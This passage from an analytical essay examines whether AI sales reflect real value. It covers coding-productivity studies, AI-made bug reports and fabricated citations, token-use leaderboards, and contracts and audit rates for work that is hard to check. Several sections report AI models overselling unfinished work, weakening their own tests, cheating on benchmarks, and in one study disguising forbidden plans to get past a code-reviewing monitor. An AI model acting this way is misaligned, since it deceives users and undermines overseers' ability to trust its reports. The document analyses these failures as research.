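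The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. In a simple version of their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If that effort stays the same and the earlier stage produces *x* times as much, the later stage produces

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The numbers 0.75 and −3 come from their estimates for autocomplete, the earliest kind of tool, which suggests code as a developer types. Even if *x* were infinite, output at the next stage would rise by only 59%. Starting from the measured increase in lines of code and applying the formula at each stage gives:

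| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 55% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The researchers chose the two parameters to fit these data, so the close match is not independent proof. Newer tools also help at later stages, and the gap between code and releases may shrink as those tools improve.

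Many AI companies charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and token use probably follows the amount of code more closely than the number of finished products. With all the tools together, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. A vendor's sales could therefore grow much faster than the number of releases its customers produce.

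Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the new software. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either.

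Demirer and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or just harder to find among so many others. Their claim that the evidence rules out gains from better-matched apps seems too strong, since an app with nine ratings may meet the needs of those nine people well. They had no data on software that companies write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the study did not measure whether customers cancelled subscriptions after building their own replacements. If many did, AI would be producing useful software while reducing the software industry's revenue.

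### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests accepted per engineer. By April 2026 active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI, though other methods gave smaller estimates.

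This was a target, but people don't seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total. However, these checks do not show what the added code was worth, as He and colleagues say.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

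Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Using the vendor's revenue to measure output would have suggested twentyfold growth. Some of the new spending replaced spending on Cursor, a tool the company was dropping.

The company may still have got good value. If the tool caused the entire increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in extra spending, less than many engineers cost per hour. A full calculation would also include the time people spent directing the AI and reviewing its work, and an estimate of what the changes were worth to the company's customers.

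Results from company-wide surveys are similarly mixed. *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing was always going to fail* (Lopopolo, 2026) cites McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI but only 39% reported any effect on company earnings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, put the share reporting an effect on earnings at 37%, even though the share of large companies using AI agents widely had risen from 27% to 40% in a year.

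These are managers' own estimates, and the lack of an effect on earnings doesn't mean the work was bad. Competition may have forced a company to pass its savings on to customers, or the gains may be too small to notice in a large firm's accounts. But the figures show that many companies keep paying for AI before they can identify a financial return.

### Who finds the mistakes?

In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system. It had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used an AI model for part of the work, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

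The department accepted and published the report before anyone reported a problem, so the sale was not evidence that the references were real. The department later said that the report's recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but a reader who can't trust the references has to check the reasoning from the beginning. Rudge could spot the errors because he knew the field. If the report had stayed private, as much consulting work does, probably nobody outside the department would have read it closely.

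Inside companies, the person who receives poor work often isn't the one who decided to use AI. Researchers from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 American office workers in 2025 about "workslop", their name for AI-generated material that looks like good work but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The survey depends on people's guesses about what was AI-generated, and BetterUp sells services to employers who worry about such problems. Still, it describes lost time that an AI vendor's sales figures could not include. An employee may use AI enthusiastically because it saves them an hour on a report, even if a colleague then loses two hours dealing with it.

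Volunteers face the same problem without having bought anything. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free tool for transferring data that's built into a vast number of devices. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, and AI made it easy to send in a plausible report. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw takes 20 hours of checking. The project stopped offering the payments in January 2026.

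Some of the AI-assisted reports were valuable, and Stenberg has praised researchers who used AI tools to find real bugs in curl. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, there are now more good bug reports than ever but vastly more bad ones. The article notes that a false report can be worse than worthless, because an expert must do most of the work of validating it before learning that it is false.

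### Polish no longer shows care

Neat formatting, fluent prose and a full list of references took time to produce, and someone willing to spend a day on presentation had probably spent some time on the content too. Readers could therefore use polish as a rough sign of care, though it never guaranteed that a report was right. Klein and Leffler's shoppers could similarly use expensive carpets as a sign that a shop meant to stay in business.

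Suppose an editor receives 100 careful reports and 100 careless ones. At first, 90 of the careful reports and 20 of the careless ones are polished, so a polished report has an 82% chance of being careful. Then AI makes polishing a report take almost no effort, and 90 of the careless reports are polished too. The chance falls to 50%. If easier writing also attracts another 300 careless reports, polished at the same rate, the chance falls to 20%. The careful authors work as hard as before, but the editor can no longer identify their reports by appearance.

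If buyers notice the change, they will pay only what work of average quality is worth, as in Akerlof's model, and careful authors may stop making the extra effort. If buyers don't notice, they will keep paying a careful author's price for careless work, as with Product B, and revenue will stay high.

The O'Reilly article describes a test of how easy it has become to produce work that looks good. Its author asked Claude Code to research an idea and received a complete scientific paper, with equations, figures, results from experiments Claude Code had actually run, and a list of mostly real references. He thought the paper was bad, and that a specialist would need two or three minutes to realise this and much longer to explain its main faults. He expects that time to increase as models improve.

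He compares this with the spread of printing, when readers faced more books than they could judge. In 1665 the first scholarly journals gave them a new signal, because an editor such as Henry Oldenburg decided what to publish. Today's readers might rely more on an author's reputation. That would protect them from much bad work, but they would also ignore good work by unknown people. They might also use AI reviewers, but a reviewer built from the same kind of model as the author may share its blind spots, as the overgenerous judge in the Remote Labor Index did.

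### When staff are judged on how much AI they use

Revenue can also rise because employees use AI for its own sake. Lopopolo describes a period of "tokenmaxxing", when companies pushed their staff to use as many tokens as possible. Meta had an internal leaderboard of token use. An engineer could climb such a ranking by running AI agents in pointless loops, generating documents that nobody would read or asking an expensive model what to have for lunch.

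Managers began with token counts because they wanted their companies to learn to use AI. That learning is hard to measure, but someone who never uses AI is unlikely to learn. They went wrong when they treated the count as the goal, a mistake that management researchers call *surrogation*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that staff who are rewarded for using tokens will put less effort into the things that the tokens were meant to improve.

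In a hypothetical company, 1,000 employees each use $100 of tokens a month on useful work. The company starts ranking employees by token use, and each adds $300 a month of pointless use. The vendor's revenue from this customer rises from $100,000 to $400,000 a month, but the quality and quantity of useful work don't rise. They may fall, because employees spend time on the pointless tasks and their colleagues have to read some of the results. The employees are spending the company's money, gain personally from the waste, and have no reason to look for a better or cheaper product.

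No public figures show how much of the AI industry's revenue comes from employees inflating their usage to meet targets or climb leaderboards. Where a company pays a fixed price per employee, extra usage adds no revenue, although a target may still lead the company to buy subscriptions that few people need. The problem may also correct itself, since Lopopolo thinks companies notice the mistake after a few months and some very large bills. What they buy after taking the leaderboard down is therefore much better evidence of what the tools are worth to them than what they bought while it was up.

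## Will paying customers bring about good AI work where quality is hard to check?

Some AI work is *hard to check*, meaning that an expert cannot find its faults quickly and no automatic test detects them. For example, a legal opinion may overlook a relevant case, or a research report may draw the wrong conclusion. A company that rewards pointless token use eventually stops because the bill gets too large, but these faults don't add to a bill. Customers will pay for good work of this kind, but people disagree about whether that is enough to make AI companies provide it.

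### Unfinished work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that paying customers will bring about good AI work where quality is hard to check. In Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he complained that AI systems often oversell their work, play down its problems and stop early while claiming to have finished.

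For example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

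Greenblatt calls this behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, not from a plan to deceive anyone. During training, a program, a person or another model grades each attempt. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same reward, and the second is usually easier to produce.

Suppose a task has one difficult part, and the grader takes 3 points off a possible 10 for any failure or omission it notices. A model that attempts the difficult part fails half the time, and the grader always notices, so its average score is 8.5. If a model skips the part without saying so, the grader notices only 20% of the time and the model averages 9.4, so training will favour silently skipping it.

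Asking a second AI system to review the work helps, but Greenblatt found that the first system's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that nothing was wrong, occasionally even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that instructions and reviews designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

### Which faults will companies fix?

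Greenblatt expects the more noticeable faults to improve fairly quickly, because they annoy paying customers and slow down AI companies' own research. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would have almost disappeared. Both predictions apply to tasks like his own and assume that the tasks get harder as the models improve.

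He thought similar faults would very likely persist in work where experts often disagree, programs can't test the answer, and checking it is about as hard as producing it. He worries most about them in research on how to keep AI systems safe once they are far more capable than people.

Greenblatt argues that a company can fix what its customers notice without fixing the rest. It might pay for better grading of the tasks that bring in the most revenue, or concentrate on results that a program can score. Neither would do much for conceptual research. He thinks a more general method, which made models work carefully even where nobody had graded similar work, would probably solve most or all of the problem, unless the models were secretly working against their developers. His pessimism therefore depends partly on companies finding the narrower fixes first.

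### How strong is the evidence?

The post is based mainly on Greenblatt's own experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are now old models. He often gave them very difficult tasks and left them to work alone for long periods, which he says is not typical use. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, oversold its work less.

In the online discussion of the post, an AI company employee praised it but thought it gave too little weight to the good news that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't seem to pursue harmful goals of their own. Other readers pointed out that employees also hide mistakes to win promotion, and that changing an AI model may be easier than changing a large organisation. Some thought many of the faults reflected a lack of ability. Whether a fault comes from incompetence or dishonesty hardly matters to a buyer, who gets the same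 unfinished report either way. It matters more for predicting the future, because companies already have strong reasons to make their models more capable.

Later measurements show that the behaviour is not confined to one user. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found a lot of overselling, as well as models weakening the checks on their own work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of one or the other. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a difficult programming test. The two studies counted different things, but the gap fits the view that cheating is much more common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

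It is less clear whether the problem grows as models improve. Rogero cites three studies. In two, more capable models generally cheated more, though each had an exception in one company's models. In the third, more capable models cheated less. Most of this research is about programming, where investigators can compare what a model claimed with what its code does. Counting oversold legal opinions would be much harder.

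### Why buyers might get good work anyway

People who buy strategy, legal advice or research also lose money when the work is bad. A drug company that follows a false lead may waste years on it. These customers would pay far more for an AI system they could rely on, so a company that could prove its system was reliable would have a large market. But reliability is hard to prove, just as it was hard for Akerlof's owners of good cars to prove that their cars were good.

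One possible answer is that skill carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to philosophy, where nobody can look up the answers. It describes Carl Shulman's proposal to build several AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuition, for example, and others to simple theories. People would find out which system did best on forecasts, mathematics and science, then ask it the philosophical questions. Humans offer some precedent, since our ancestors were never selected for good philosophy but evolved a general ability to reason that also works there.

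The post also argues that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. If so, philosophers could train an AI system somewhat better than themselves, which could then judge the next one, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He accepts that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones.

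The argument about skill is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's complaint, because a model may have the skill for a task and still do it carelessly if its training didn't penalize carelessness. Testing a model on forecasts only shows what it does on questions that somebody will score. Recognizing good work also isn't always easier than producing it. For example, checking that a chess move is the best one available can be as hard as finding it, even when anyone can see that the move captures a queen.

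Buyers can also make partial checks. A company that uses an AI system for strategic advice could score any forecasts that come due, look up a sample of its sources, and see whether its advice changes when someone rewords the question. Few human consultants would agree to be tested like this, so an AI adviser could be better tested than the person it replaced. Such tests would reward accuracy only if buyers cared about the results, and the public often prefers confident commentators to accurate ones.

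### Two attempts to automate research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a way to test AI systems on work that is normally hard to judge. They approached researchers who had written two papers but not yet published them. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days to answer it, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they knew what a good answer would involve.

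The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

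The results support Greenblatt's view that AI systems do badly on open-ended work, but not his account of how they do badly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the agents' records. The agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and their own automatic reviews never recommended acceptance. At the first deadline, the agents submitted their papers along with these unfavorable reviews. A customer who read the reviews would have known the work fell short. The study covered only two papers, though, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI system's answer to a question they had already answered themselves.

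*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports much better results on research with a measurable target. The agents, which also ran on Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery, deception and making up facts. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

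The researchers made the score hard to cheat. Agents never saw the test questions, and another AI system read their code before it ran. For each kind of behaviour, the score combined three to five tests using a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the results and takes the appropriate root. A method that fixed 90% of the problem on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also held back one test the agents didn't know about.

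The agents' top method improved the hidden test result for all ten behaviours. For seven of them, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after about six hours on average. They cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. But the improvements carried over to larger models and to a separate kind of test, which luck alone would not explain.

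The two studies differ in what the agents had to work out. Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within hours whether an idea worked, because people had already decided what counted as flattery or deception and built several tests for each. When the agents aimed at only one test, their improvements did not carry over. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Customers who can pay for a set of good tests may therefore get good research cheaply, but Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

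Even with these precautions, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the system that approved its code.

### What exactly should the buyer pay for?

If buyers can't judge work when they receive it, they could try to write a contract that makes bad work unprofitable. Some sellers of AI customer service already charge only for cases the system resolves. But the contract has to define "resolved". Suppose a case counts as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a human. Of 1,000 customers, 600 get the help they need, 250 give up and 150 ask for a human, so the seller is paid for 850 cases. If the seller then makes the button for reaching a human harder to find, and 100 of those 150 give up instead, it is paid for 950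 cases while still helping only 600 customers.

The buyer could instead contact a random sample of customers a week later and pay according to what they report. This is better, though a customer may not know that the answer he got about his pension was wrong. Who counts the successes also matters, because a seller will be generous and a buyer can save money by disputing good work. An outsider paid a fixed fee has less reason to favour either.

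Buyers can learn something about a seller from the guarantee it offers. Suppose two firms each promise to pay $10,000 if a customer finds a serious error in a report. The careful firm makes such errors in 2% of its reports and the careless one in 20%. If customers find every error, the guarantee costs the careful firm an average of $200 per report and the careless one $2,000, which may be more than the careless firm can afford. If customers find only 5% of errors, the costs fall to $10 and $100. The careless firm can then easily offer the same guarantee, so buyers learn little from it.

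Insurers have more money at stake than most single customers and can compare insurance claims across many sellers. An insurer that covers losses from faulty AI advice might inspect sellers' methods, charge careless sellers more and make each seller bear part of any loss. But insurers learn about faults mainly from claims. Faults that nobody discovers produce no claims, so they would be cheap to insure however much harm they did.

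Some work is hard to check only at first. A plan for entering a new market may be much easier to judge a year later, so the buyer could hold back part of the fee until then. But good plans can fail and bad ones can succeed. Suppose a careful plan succeeds 70% of the time and a sloppy one 50%, and sloppy work saves the seller $400. A payment for success makes care worthwhile for the seller only if it is at least $400/0.2 = $2,000. If care raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, from 65% to 70%, the payment must be at least $8,000. A careful seller would then receive $5,600 on average, perhaps for a job that would normally cost $1,000, unless the seller first paid the buyer a large deposit.

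AI developers can also take account of delayed results, as OpenAI planned to do after ChatGPT became too flattering. But this may favour faults that take even longer to appear. Greenblatt worries that much more capable systems trained on long-term results could learn to tamper with how those results are later judged.

The buyer could also ask experts to review the work without telling them who or what produced it. Their prejudices about AI would then matter less, but they would still have their ordinary disagreements. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which a leading AI conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

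A seller can exploit noisy reviews by reporting only the favourable ones, as an issuer can when shopping for credit ratings. An AI system can write papers cheaply, so its owner can submit many, advertise the one that is accepted and not mention the rest. The buyer can prevent this by choosing which work to send for review.

### How often does a buyer need to check?

Expert review is expensive, but a buyer doesn't have to review everything if the seller can't predict which jobs will be checked. Four quantities determine how many checks are needed:

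- *w* is the fee for the job.
- *s* is what the seller saves by doing it sloppily.
- *a* is the chance that the buyer checks the job.
- *F* is a penalty that the seller pays, on top of losing the fee, if a check finds sloppy work.

Sloppy work gains the seller *s* for certain. It also brings a chance *a* of losing *w* + *F*. If checks always find the fault and the seller cares only about average profit, honest work pays at least as well when

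*a*(*w* + *F*) ≥ *s*.

Suppose the fee is $1,000 and sloppy work saves the seller $400. If a seller who is caught loses only the fee, the buyer has to check at least 400/1,000 = 40% of jobs to deter sloppy work. Adding a $3,000 penalty lowers that to 400/4,000 = 10%. If each check costs $500, the penalty cuts the average cost of checking from $200 to $50 per job.

This assumes that the checker always finds the fault. If a check finds it only with probability *d*, the condition becomes *ad*(*w* + *F*) ≥ *s*, and the buyer needs many more checks:

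| Chance that a check finds the fault | Jobs to check without a penalty | Jobs to check with a $3,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | impossible | 50% |
| 5% | impossible | impossible |
| 0% | impossible | impossible |

If a check has a 5% chance of detecting bad work, even checking every job won't deter it unless the penalty rises to $7,000. If checks can't detect bad work at all, no penalty will deter it. Repeated measurements in Gujarat helped make auditors honest because a second inspector could measure the same chimney, but nobody can take a similar measurement to find out whether a strategy was the best available.

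Raising the penalty also becomes unfair when checkers make mistakes. Suppose they find 50% of real faults but also reject 10% of sound work. Deterrence depends on the difference between these two rates, so with a $3,000 penalty the buyer has to check 400/(0.4 × 4,000) = 25% of jobs. An honest seller then loses an average of $100 per job to false accusations and will want a higher fee to compensate. If the checkers reject good and bad work equally often, the penalty gives sellers no reason to be careful.

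AI work has the advantage that checking a sample can reveal faults in the rest, because the same system may produce thousands of reports and make the same kinds of mistake in many of them. Suppose a company buys 1,000 reports, of which 10% have a serious fault, and has experts check 50 of them. If the experts notice half of the serious faults in the reports they check, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one. The company can then look for the same fault in the other reports, or change supplier. Losing such a large customer may hurt the seller more than any penalty in the contract.

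### When the work is optimised against the checks

The AI company pays the penalty, and the work changes only if the company changes its system. If the company trains the system to pass the buyer's checks, the reports may get better or the faults may get harder to find. Suppose checks find half the faults, and with a $3,000 penalty the buyer checks just enough jobs at 20%. If training then makes the faults half as easy to find, the buyer needs to check 40%. But because the checks now find fewer faults, the buyer may think the work has improved and check less.

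Greenblatt noticed something similar on a small scale. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the AI system doing it had already used periodic reviews to guide its work. A buyer can reduce this problem by keeping some checks secret from the seller, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden tests. The buyer can also include a few reports with known errors to see how many the checkers catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so catching most of them doesn't prove that the checks work.

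*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) discusses the hardest case, AI systems that do research on making later AI systems safe. If the research fails and everyone knows it, people can delay the next system. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which they think could happen even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. A customer who doesn't know about these errors can't use a contract to penalize the seller for them, and won't take her business elsewhere because of them.

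Better ways of checking would help with such errors, but individual customers have little reason to pay to develop them because most of the benefit would go to others, as with basic research. A new method for finding mistakes in AI research would also be hard to check, at least until someone could reliably tell whether it found the mistakes that matter.
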